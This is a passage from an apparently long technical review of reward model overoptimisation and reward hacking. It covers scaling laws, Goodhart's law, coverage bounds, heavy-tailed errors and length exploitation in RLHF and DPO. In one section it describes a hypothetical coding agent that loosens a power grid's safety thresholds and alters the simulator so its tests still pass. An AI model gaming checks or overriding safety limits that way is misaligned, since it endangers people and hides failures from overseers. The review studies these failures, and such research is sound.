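| Best-of-n | a/(2b) | a²/(4b) | a/b |
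| Reinforcement learning | exp(a/b − 1) | b·exp(a/b − 1) | exp(a/b) |

(In one figure caption, Gao and colleagues give a/(2b) as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

In an invented best-of-n example with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the gain peaks at 0.8 standard deviations when d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. The gain falls to zero at 16 nats, but reaching that point would take about 24 million answers per prompt. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, its gain peaks at 0.90 at 20 nats and returns to zero at 148 nats.

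Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it on samples of up to 60,000 answers, where it predicted the gold reward well. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried formulas with a finite slope there, but those either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which kept rising while the gold reward fell.

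### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models allowed more optimisation and reached higher peaks. For best-of-n, both a and b changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a could stay the same for every size while b shrank as the proxy grew. Because b appears inside an exponential, a modest reduction in b has a large effect. In the example above, lowering b from 0.20 to 0.16 would move the peak from 20 nats to 70 and raise the gain from 0.90 to 1.34.

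More comparisons also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how a and b depend on the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass this threshold, although Gao and colleagues warn that some of their internal results contradict this. Repeating the same data made little difference. Random guessing gives a log loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 on new pairs, four passes gave 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

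In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a larger policy did not exploit the proxy's mistakes noticeably more than a smaller one. When they replaced their 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly identical. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from better answers. They tested only two policy sizes, both small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about today's models. They also caution that their curves may break down for a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model.

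The KL divergence is a poor guide for comparing optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and also took longer to overoptimise. Much of a policy's movement may have nothing to do with quality, such as a change in favourite phrases that affects neither reward model's score. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that when the two methods reached equal proxy rewards, people rated their summaries about equally, although reinforcement learning had moved the policy further. In the comments on *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a forum post about the paper, the researchers explained that they used the KL divergence mostly because earlier work had.

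### Why the KL penalty did not help

Developers add a KL penalty partly to keep the policy near answers that the reward model can score accurately. Gao and colleagues left it out of most of their experiments, then tested several strengths of it on a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point. But at any given KL divergence from that point, the penalised policies had about the same gold reward as a policy trained without a penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early.

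The formula for the optimal penalised policy, π₀(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x), suggests why. Among all policies at the same average distance from the reference policy, this one has the highest proxy reward. The penalty therefore yields more proxy reward at a given distance, as Gao and colleagues observed. But the penalty contains no information about which high scores are mistaken. If a bad answer and a good one have equal scores, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold reward, so the gap between the two widened.

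A penalty can still prevent damage by stopping the policy before the peak, if the developer knows roughly where the peak is. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, already limits how much the policy changes at each update. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, and they did not know why.

If people label fresh comparisons during training, developers can also replace the proxy before it fails. Gao and colleagues calculated what this might achieve if a policy travelled a total distance d in k equal stages, each with a new reward model. Adding up the gains from k stages of length d/k gives

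R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The improvement over a single stage is b·d·log k. This is extrapolated from the fitted curve, not measured in an experiment, and it assumes that a and b stay the same in every stage and that the distances add together.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

Overoptimisation also occurs with DPO, which uses no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. All three adjust the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' log ratios. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, IPO's is lowest at a fixed gap, and SLiC's stops falling once the gap is large enough.

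Each method was tested at each model size with seven penalty strengths, and GPT-4 compared the policy's summaries with those in the dataset. The win rate generally rose and then fell as the policy's KL divergence from the starting model increased. Policies allowed to move far from the starting model often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest policy moved furthest and overoptimised almost at once. The largest was more robust, and with IPO its win rate showed little or no decline.

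Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted them about as well, so the data support a hump-shaped curve but don't show which formula is right. Here GPT-4's judgements are the gold measure, in place of both people and the gold reward model.

Part of the explanation is that the comparisons don't determine how probable uncompared answers should be. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the reference policy gives the first two equal probability, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one vote the other way. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives those two answers equal probability. The policy could give each 50%, or give each 1% and put 98% on the uncompared third answer. Rafailov and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial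 task with a single comparison and found that DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

Among policies of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between how well a policy's implicit reward predicted preferences and how often its summaries won.

### How much can more comparisons buy?

Gao and colleagues left open how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose an answer:

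achievable gain ≈ constant × √( min{ log M, K } )

M is the number of comparisons, and K is the KL budget, the average distance in nats that the policy may move from the reference policy. The smaller of log M and K sets the limit.

Their theory starts from a large collection of possible answers. Each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. Someone compares M pairs of answers, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of which prompt will come up. The reference policy knows nothing about the rewards, so it earns μ on average. Aouad and colleagues prove that a policy with access to the comparisons can gain at most

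gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The proof has two halves, one for each quantity inside the minimum.

The first half uses a general inequality. For any quantity f and any two distributions P and Q, the average of f under P is at most KL(P ‖ Q) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under Q. Let P describe the optimised policy's choices and Q the reference policy's, and set f = t(R − μ), where R is the reward of the chosen answer and t is any positive number. The reference policy chooses without regard to reward, so its R is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution, and the average of exp(t(R − μ)) is at most exp(t²σ²/2). Therefore

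t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, and so gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives gain ≤ σ√(2K). This matches the early part of the best-of-n curve, where the gold reward rises in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

The second half counts answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of those are relevant to a given prompt. Any answer outside the comparisons has an expected reward of μ whatever the labels are, so choosing it gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of Z, where Z is the largest value of R − μ among the relevant compared answers, or zero if none is positive. The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials, so

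average of exp(tZ) ≤ 1 + 2pM·exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM)·exp(t²σ²/2)

By Jensen's inequality, exp(t × average of Z) is no larger than the left-hand side. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same choice of t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The argument does not depend on the labels, so the limit would hold even if every comparison gave the exact rewards of both answers.

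Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the limit. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers takes no more than M comparisons and ranks them all. The policy then draws a random group of the relevant answers, small enough to stay within the KL budget, and chooses the top-ranked one. When K and p√(2M) are large, the gain is close to σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Since log √M is half of log M, this is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. Noisy labels slow the ranking down but don't change the form of the result.

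### What the formula implies in numbers

Increasing the number of comparisons, M, 500-fold from 600 to 300,000 raises the square root of log M only from 2.53 to 3.55. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, it would grow by 40%. Doubling the gain available from 600 comparisons would then take 600⁴ comparisons, or about 130 billion.

The gain in reward grows just as slowly with KL divergence. Best-of-8,192 has a KL divergence of about 8.0 nats, so the first half of the proof allows a gain of at most √16 = 4 standard deviations. If rewards are normally distributed and known perfectly, picking the best of 8,192 answers gains about 3.8 standard deviations, so best-of-n comes close to the largest gain its KL divergence allows when the score is accurate.

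Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the budget K grow at the same rate as log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, and they warn that a larger one risks overoptimisation. Their theorem supports only part of that warning, because it proves that the gain stops growing when the data run out but not that it falls.

### Testing the formula

In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA as the gold reward and built their proxies on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A fixed 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, which gave 300 separate pairs per prompt and 300,000 comparisons in total. The smallest dataset had 600 comparisons from two prompts.

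They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each dataset size, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192. They also simulated an optimal policy with a KL penalty by weighting each answer in the pool by exp(proxy reward/β), a method called exponential tilting. In some runs, they added noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels.

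They then fitted straight lines to the peak gold reward using four functions of M. The table shows R², the share of the variation each fit explained, for four of the ten settings.

| Proxy size | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noiseless | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
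| 4B | Noiseless | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they don't reliably distinguish √(log M) from log M. Plain log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, though none of the statistical tests found a significant difference there. With noiseless labels and larger proxies, the tests favoured √(log M). The R² range of 97% to 99% in the paper's abstract holds for noiseless labels; with noisy labels, R² was 95% to 96%.

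The two functions are hard to tell apart because √(log M) is almost a straight line in log M over this range. Halfway along, it is above the line by only about 4% of the total rise. The functions differ more when extrapolated. For another thousandfold increase in comparisons, √(log M) gives a further gain of 0.85 times the rise already observed, while log M gives 1.11 times.

The experiment doesn't test the minimum in the formula either. If the short formula were exact, then with n capped at 8,192 the gain should have stopped growing at about 3,000 comparisons, where log M passes 8.0. Instead, it kept growing up to 300,000. This is consistent with the theory, because p is unknown and the upper and lower limits put the crossing point at very different dataset sizes, but the data don't show where the KL budget starts to limit the gain.

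The number of prompts grew along with M, from two to 1,000, so some of the benefit may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. A developer who collected 300,000 comparisons on two prompts would probably do worse. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold reward to find the best n, which a developer without a gold reward can't do. No people judged the answers, and no policy was trained because both methods only select or reweight answers that a fixed model had already written. Aouad and colleagues leave both kinds of test to future work.

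### What the theory leaves out

The theory assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so comparisons give no information about an answer that was in none of them, and its expected reward is the average. Real reward models can do better because new answers share features with the ones people compared. All of the test answers in the experiment were new to the proxies, yet choosing among them by proxy reward still gave better answers. The theory represents this generalisation only through p, the chance that an answer already compared is relevant to the next prompt. It doesn't account for cases where the network learns a feature correctly from familiar answers but misapplies it to unfamiliar ones.

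The theory also doesn't produce the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. In their proof that the limit is nearly achievable, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy that scores each answer at its posterior mean, the average reward it would have given everything the comparisons reveal. For any policy that chooses on the basis of the comparisons and the prompt,

average gold reward = average proxy reward

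A larger KL budget can't lower the highest achievable proxy reward, so optimising this proxy harder may leave the expected gold reward unchanged but can't lower it.

Suppose that, given the comparisons, an answer is equally likely to be worth 3 or −3. Its posterior mean is 0, so the ideal proxy ranks it below an answer known to be worth 1. A trained network might score the uncertain answer at 2, and a policy that moved from the known answer towards the uncertain one would then lose reward on average. Limited data explains why the answer's value is uncertain, but the loss comes from scoring it at 2 instead of 0. Overoptimisation therefore requires a proxy that scores some answers higher than the evidence justifies, and a policy that moves towards those answers.

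## Why does optimisation find the errors, and when is the damage severe?

The harm from overoptimisation depends on which answers the reward model overrates, and by how much. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law. Best-of-n sampling illustrates two of them, the regressional and the extremal.

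### Ordinary noise

Regressional Goodhart is the disappointment that comes from choosing on a noisy score. Suppose an answer's true quality V and the error X in its score are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The proxy reward is U = V + X. Quality and error contribute to the sum in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of it:

average of V given U = U/2

The best of 1,000 answers then has an average score of 4.58 and an average quality of 2.29. A developer who took the score at face value would expect twice the actual quality, but the chosen answer is still far better than a typical one. Drawing more answers keeps helping, because a higher score always means a higher expected quality. If the error had nine times the variance of quality, only a tenth of the apparent gain would be real, but drawing more answers would still help.

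### Rare large errors

In extremal Goodhart, the score tracks quality over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Suppose the score is exact except for one answer in 10,000. These flawed answers are of average quality, but the reward model gives each a score of 6, which beats practically everything else. Best-of-n then picks a good answer only if none of the n is flawed, so

average quality = 0.9999ⁿ × (average of the largest of n standard normal values)

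| Answers drawn (n) | Quality with an exact score | Quality with normal noise | Chance of choosing a flawed answer | Quality with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1% | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 10% | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 63% | 1.42 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 3.10 | Over 99.9% | 0.00 |

Up to about 1,000 answers, the flawed score does better than the noisy one. The quality of the answers it picks peaks a little below 1,000 and then collapses, much like the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Making the flaw ten times rarer would not prevent the collapse, but it would move the peak to about 7,000 answers and raise it from 2.9 to 3.5.

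The flaw would barely affect measured accuracy. On average, 10,000 random pairs contain two flawed answers, and a flawed answer is the worse of its pair about half the time, so the reward model ranks 99.99% of pairs correctly. A test on 1,000 pairs would find no mistake nine times out of ten. Accuracy is an average over the answers that the reference policy usually gives, whereas optimisation searches for the highest-scoring answer, however rare it is.

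### How the policy magnifies errors

Training with a KL penalty also magnifies these errors, because the optimal policy weights each answer's probability under the reference policy by exp(score/β). In the example, flawed answers make up 0.01% of the reference policy's output. When β is 1, they make up 2.4% of the optimal policy's output, and average quality is 0.98. When β is 0.5, they make up 69%, and average quality drops to 0.62, although an exact score would have raised it to 2. The score's average squared error is 0.004 under the reference policy and about 25 under the optimal policy for β = 0.5.

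A short calculation shows which errors do damage. Let r be the true reward and e the error in the learned one. Consider the reward r + t·e, which changes from the true reward to the learned one as t goes from 0 to 1, and let π_t be the optimal policy for it. Differentiating the formula for that policy gives

d/dt (average true reward under π_t) = (1/β) · Cov_t(r, e)

Cov_t is the covariance over the policy's own answers, so errors lower the true reward when the most overrated of those answers tend to be the worse ones. Noise that is independent of quality has zero covariance with it, so at a given β it does not lower the true reward, although it moves the policy further from the reference policy. Lowering β increases the factor 1/β and makes the covariance depend more on the highest-scoring answers, where the reward model may have had little data.

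Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, turn this into a guarantee for a simple neural network. In their model, an answer is a list of random normal numbers, and its true reward depends on a single weighted sum of them. The network learns the weights and then the reward from noisy numerical ratings. They prove that

loss of true reward ≤ (2/β) · B · D · (root-mean-square error of the learned reward)

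B is the largest absolute value of the true reward, and D measures how well the distribution used for fitting covers the policies π_t. The error is measured after subtracting the best constant, since adding a constant to the reward doesn't affect the policy.

Keeping the guarantee equally strong takes many more ratings as β falls. If the true reward has an ordinary rounded peak, the part of Higuchi and colleagues' bound due to limited data grows as β to the power −1.375 and shrinks only as the fourth root of the number of ratings. Keeping this part the same when β is halved therefore takes about 45 times as many ratings, even if D doesn't get worse. Higuchi and colleagues conclude that developers should lower β only as far as their data allow. These are upper limits on the loss, so a real policy may do much better. The analysis also covers ratings rather than comparisons.

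### Coverage as a number

Coverage has a precise definition in this theory. Let μ be the distribution of answers in the training data and π the policy. One measure of coverage is the largest value of π(y | x)/μ(y | x), the factor by which the policy has made an answer more common than it was in the data. A gentler measure averages the square of this ratio:

C = √( average over μ of (π/μ)² )

Small values mean good coverage. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

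average size of error under π ≤ C × (root-mean-square error under μ)

If the data come from the reference policy, the largest ratio for best-of-n is n, and C is n/√(2n − 1), or roughly √(n/2). For n = 10,000, C is about 71. The flawed score's root-mean-square error is 0.061 under the reference policy, so the inequality limits the average error among the chosen answers to 4.3. The actual average is about 3.8, which is close to this limit.

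If the policy gives an answer that never occurs in the data, C is infinite. Real reward models can still score such an answer correctly because answers share features. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, define coverage for the case where the true reward is a weighted sum of known features:

coverage coefficient = ‖ Σ^(−1/2) (φ* − v) ‖

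Here φ* is the average feature list of the best policy's answers, and v is any fixed feature list chosen as a baseline. The matrix Σ averages the products of feature differences within the compared pairs, so it is large in directions where the paired answers differed a lot. With one feature, the coefficient is the distance from φ* to v divided by the typical difference within a pair. If paired answers typically differ by 0.1 and the best policy's average is 1 away from the baseline, the coefficient is 10. The error bound is proportional to the coefficient divided by the square root of the number of comparisons, so a coefficient of 10 requires 100 times as many comparisons as a coefficient of 1 for the same guarantee.

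### Why more comparisons may not help

Zhu and colleagues' guarantee requires coverage only of the best policy's answers, but it applies to a cautious method that lowers the scores of poorly covered answers. Ordinary reward models use maximum likelihood, which picks the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Zhu and colleagues prove that this can fail even when the best answers are well covered. In their example with four possible answers, the policy that picks the highest-scoring answer loses at least 0.1 units of reward on average, for any number of comparisons above one. The cautious method's loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

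In a simpler example, answer A is the best and 20 other answers are each worth 1 point less. People have compared each of the 20 with A once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a worse answer wins its only comparison 27% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the 20 wins is 99.8%. If each answer has its own score, maximum likelihood puts every winner above A, and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The policy then almost always picks an answer that is 1 point worse than A. Even a million comparisons between A and answers outside the 20 would not correct this.

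Most of the worse answers here lose and get low scores, so maximum likelihood isn't biased in their favour. But the policy passes over the underrated answers and picks one of the overrated ones. Real reward models are less extreme because answers share features, but the same can happen to a feature that appears in few comparisons.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty or limit can fail to keep the policy among familiar answers when extreme errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed and have a finite average, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

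Suppose the chance that a reference policy's answer scores above t is 1/t³, so that one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers one time in 100 raises the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of 0.15 nats. A policy that gives answers scoring above a million one time in 100,000 achieves about the same gain with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with a chance of exp(−t), a gain of 10 made in this way would require a divergence of nearly 10 nats however high the threshold.

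If true quality is light-tailed, a policy that has barely moved from the reference policy can't have changed its average quality much. It then gets an enormous proxy reward for answers that are no better on average. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The proof doesn't require error and quality to be independent, but it shows only that such policies exist. Whether training finds one depends on the algorithm, and Kwa and colleagues think the KL divergence would more likely grow along with the reward.

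Best-of-n can't reach these policies, because it never makes an answer more than n times as likely. The policy that has an average log ratio of 0.0003 nats makes some answers 10 trillion times as likely. A limit on the largest ratio π/π₀ therefore protects against rare errors in a way that a limit on the average log ratio does not.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token strings looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous because of an outlier. The researchers also searched directly for strings that Starling overrated. A policy that used the best string from this search 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points of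 reward, with a KL divergence of 13 nats.

These results are reassuring about catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, but samples of this size are too small to show much about very rare answers. A flaw that affects one answer in 10,000 would appear only once or twice among 16,000 texts. The tests also covered only two models, both from before mid-2024.

Light tails don't rule out overoptimisation either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if quality and error are independent and light-tailed and quality has no upper limit. But Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, and Kwa and colleagues attribute this to errors that depend on quality.

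Even unbiased errors can depend on quality in a harmful way. Suppose quality is standard normal, and the score is exact for very good and very bad answers but has noise with a standard deviation of 2 for answers whose quality is between −1 and 1. The noise is zero on average at every level of quality. But an extremely high score is now far more likely to come from a mediocre answer with a lucky error than from an excellent one. As the developer raises the score required, average quality approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the noisy answers a high score favours those with quality near 1.)

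### Rewards that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* when a proxy reward is safe no matter how a developer optimises it. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such policies exist, raising the proxy reward can never lower the true one.

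Requiring that a proxy reward never disagree with the true reward about which policy is better is very strict. Even a proxy that ranks every answer correctly can fail. Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and proxy rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0. A policy that answers A 60% of the time and C 40% earns an average of 1.2 under both rewards. A policy that always answers B earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 1.5, so it is worse than the mixed policy by the true reward but better by the proxy.

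An average reward is a linear function of the policy's probabilities. If two linear functions never rank two mixtures in opposite orders, either they increase in the same direction or one of them is constant. So in a case like this one, the proxy must equal the true reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, unless one of the rewards is the same for every policy. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally, for tasks with many steps, that if the set of policies includes every small adjustment of at least one policy, two unhackable, non-constant rewards must rank all the policies identically.

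This result still holds when optimisation is limited. Skalse and colleagues show this for policies that score close to the best on the proxy and for nearly deterministic policies. The same reasoning covers all policies within a fixed KL divergence of a reference policy that gives every answer a nonzero probability, because small adjustments to the reference policy stay within the limit.

The requirement is weaker when there are finitely many policies to choose from. Suppose a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 point under the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never scores a worse combination above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that for a finite set of policies, any true reward has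 an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding a condition. The condition fails if, for example, every policy is a mixture of the same two answers.

A hackable proxy may do little actual damage. A tiny disagreement between the proxy and the true reward over a single pair of policies is enough to make the proxy hackable, even if training would never reach either policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Their result rules out a proof of safety that works for every policy, so any guarantee has to depend on how far the policy moves and where the errors are.

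### Rewards that are right on average

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a guarantee of this kind, requiring only that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation c over the reference policy's behaviour. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the reference policy. In one test, a larger reward model served as the true reward for a chatbot. Training without a penalty lowered the true reward from 16.4 to 9.2, even though the two rewards were correlated at the start.

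Their main theorem is easy to derive for a chatbot that gives one answer at a time. Rescale both rewards to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The proxy can then be written as

proxy reward = c · (true reward) + √(1 − c²) · Z

where Z has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. All this holds under the reference policy. Under a new policy π, the average of Z can be as high as √χ², where

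χ² = (average over π₀ of (π/π₀)²) − 1

This chi-squared divergence equals C² − 1 when the data come from the reference policy. Rearranging gives

gain in true reward ≥ (1/c) · [ gain in proxy reward − √( (1 − c²) · χ² ) ]

If the right-hand side is positive, the policy has improved. The flawed score in the best-of-n example has a correlation of 0.998 with true quality, so the guarantee can be compared with what actually happens:

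| Answers drawn (n) | Guaranteed gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 2.14 | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 1.05 | 1.42 |
| 100,000 | −0.08 | 0.00 |

The guarantee rises and falls with the actual gain, and both disappear at about the same point. The guarantee also explains why Laidlaw and colleagues prefer a χ² penalty to a KL penalty. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π₀, while χ² averages the ratio itself, so χ² grows much faster when the policy favours rare answers. The heavy-tailed policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats has a χ² of 100 million.

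A developer doesn't know c. In the example, a sample of 1,000 answers from the reference policy would contain no flawed answers nine times out of ten. In those cases the measured correlation would be exactly 1, and the formula would imply that the whole proxy gain was real at any n. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of hacking also excludes damage that leaves the policy above its starting point, so it doesn't cover the halving of quality between n = 1,000 and n = 10,000.

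### When the reward depends on outcomes

In all these examples the worst result is a bad answer. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that acts in the world and is rewarded for the outcome. Its example is an imagined coding agent that runs a power grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent could not do this much harm because it could not make these changes.

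Their theorem says how much information about people's preferences a fixed proxy must contain for a fully capable agent to be safe. Rewards run from −1 to 1. Let s be the lowest acceptable average reward, and let q be slightly more than the average reward from pursuing an unrelated goal. Let p be the chance that even the most attainable outcome is possible in the environment the agent turns out to face. Then

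bits of information needed ≥ (1/p) · KL( s ‖ q )

KL(s ‖ q) is the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities s and q. With s at 0.5 and q at 0.001, it is about 4 bits. The factor 1/p makes the requirement large. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to identify enough safe ones that at least one is likely to be available. If p is one in a million, the requirement is about 4 million bits. A comparison between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least that many comparisons.

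The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one outcome's reward reveals nothing about another's. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into known groups with the same reward. They argue that this helps little, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. If they were instead possible independently, grouping could help a lot. In a group of a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, at least one would be possible 63% of the time, and the requirement would fall from 4 million bits to about 6. Real cases lie between these extremes, but the theorem doesn't determine where.

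The argument is weaker for a reward model that scores a chatbot's answer as a piece of text. The policy can produce any text, so p is 1. Text optimised for an unrelated reward is then about as bad as random text, but the theorem applies only where pursuing the wrong goal is much worse than acting at random. The theorem becomes more relevant when developers reward agents for the results of long tasks.

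Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result about limited optimisation, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits of information the designer can supply, some combination of proxy and KL penalty strength lets the agent do better than any policy chosen without information. The result requires only that the best uninformed policies don't always perform equally well. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right strength.

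## What have trained policies exploited?

A reward model could overrate almost any kind of answer, and we can't tell from the theory which kinds a policy will find. Chat models have repeatedly learned to write longer answers and to agree more with the user. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists both among the four main forms of reward hacking and calls exploiting writing style, especially length, the most common.

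A policy may pick up such a habit because people prefer it, in which case the reward model predicted their choices correctly, or because the reward model gives a feature more weight than people do. Further comparisons from the same people can correct that overweighting, but they will only confirm a preference those people actually have.

### Answer length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models and policies on three datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers to each prompt, with instructions to make one better than the other. The researchers measured how closely the reward model's score tracked length among eight answers to the same prompt, then how much longer the policy's answers became during training.

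| Dataset | How often the longer answer won | Correlation of score with length | Average tokens before and after training | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

For the last column, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers of similar length and compared the average reward before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, answers of a given length scored hardly any higher after training, so nearly all the gain came from longer answers. Stack looks better partly because its answers were already close to the length limit.

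In one experiment, researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, language-model judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges may favour length too, but that can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained policy's.

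A 55.7% win rate for longer answers and a 0.72 correlation between reward and length don't prove that the reward model invented the bias. If people chose by length alone but made many mistakes, the longer answer might win only 55.7% of the time, and a correct score would still correlate perfectly with length. A better test is to discard comparisons until longer and shorter answers win equally often, then retrain. On WebGPT this removed the correlation, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. The reward model had apparently learned little besides length from the human labels, though the smaller dataset may also have reduced accuracy. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62 after balancing, so the length bias must have come from something other than the overall win rate, such as features that tend to accompany length or the network's own tendencies.

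More recent experiments show much less growth in answer length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama chat model against a Skywork reward model, and its average answer grew from 192 tokens to 204, a rise of 6% compared with 130% on WebGPT. This comparison makes the newer reward model look somewhat better than it is, because Meta had already trained the starting model on preferences, which may have lengthened its answers before the experiment.

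*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a language model that serves more than 200 internal applications at one company. When trained on the reward score alone, the policy padded its answers by asking questions and answering them itself. With a length penalty and a stronger KL penalty, answers to in-house requests grew only from 259 to 286 tokens, and answers on a public benchmark became shorter. When the developers added in-house comparisons to the reward model's training data, the same procedure produced 362 tokens per in-house answer and a lower quality score. They suspect the reward model learned superficial stylistic biases from those comparisons.

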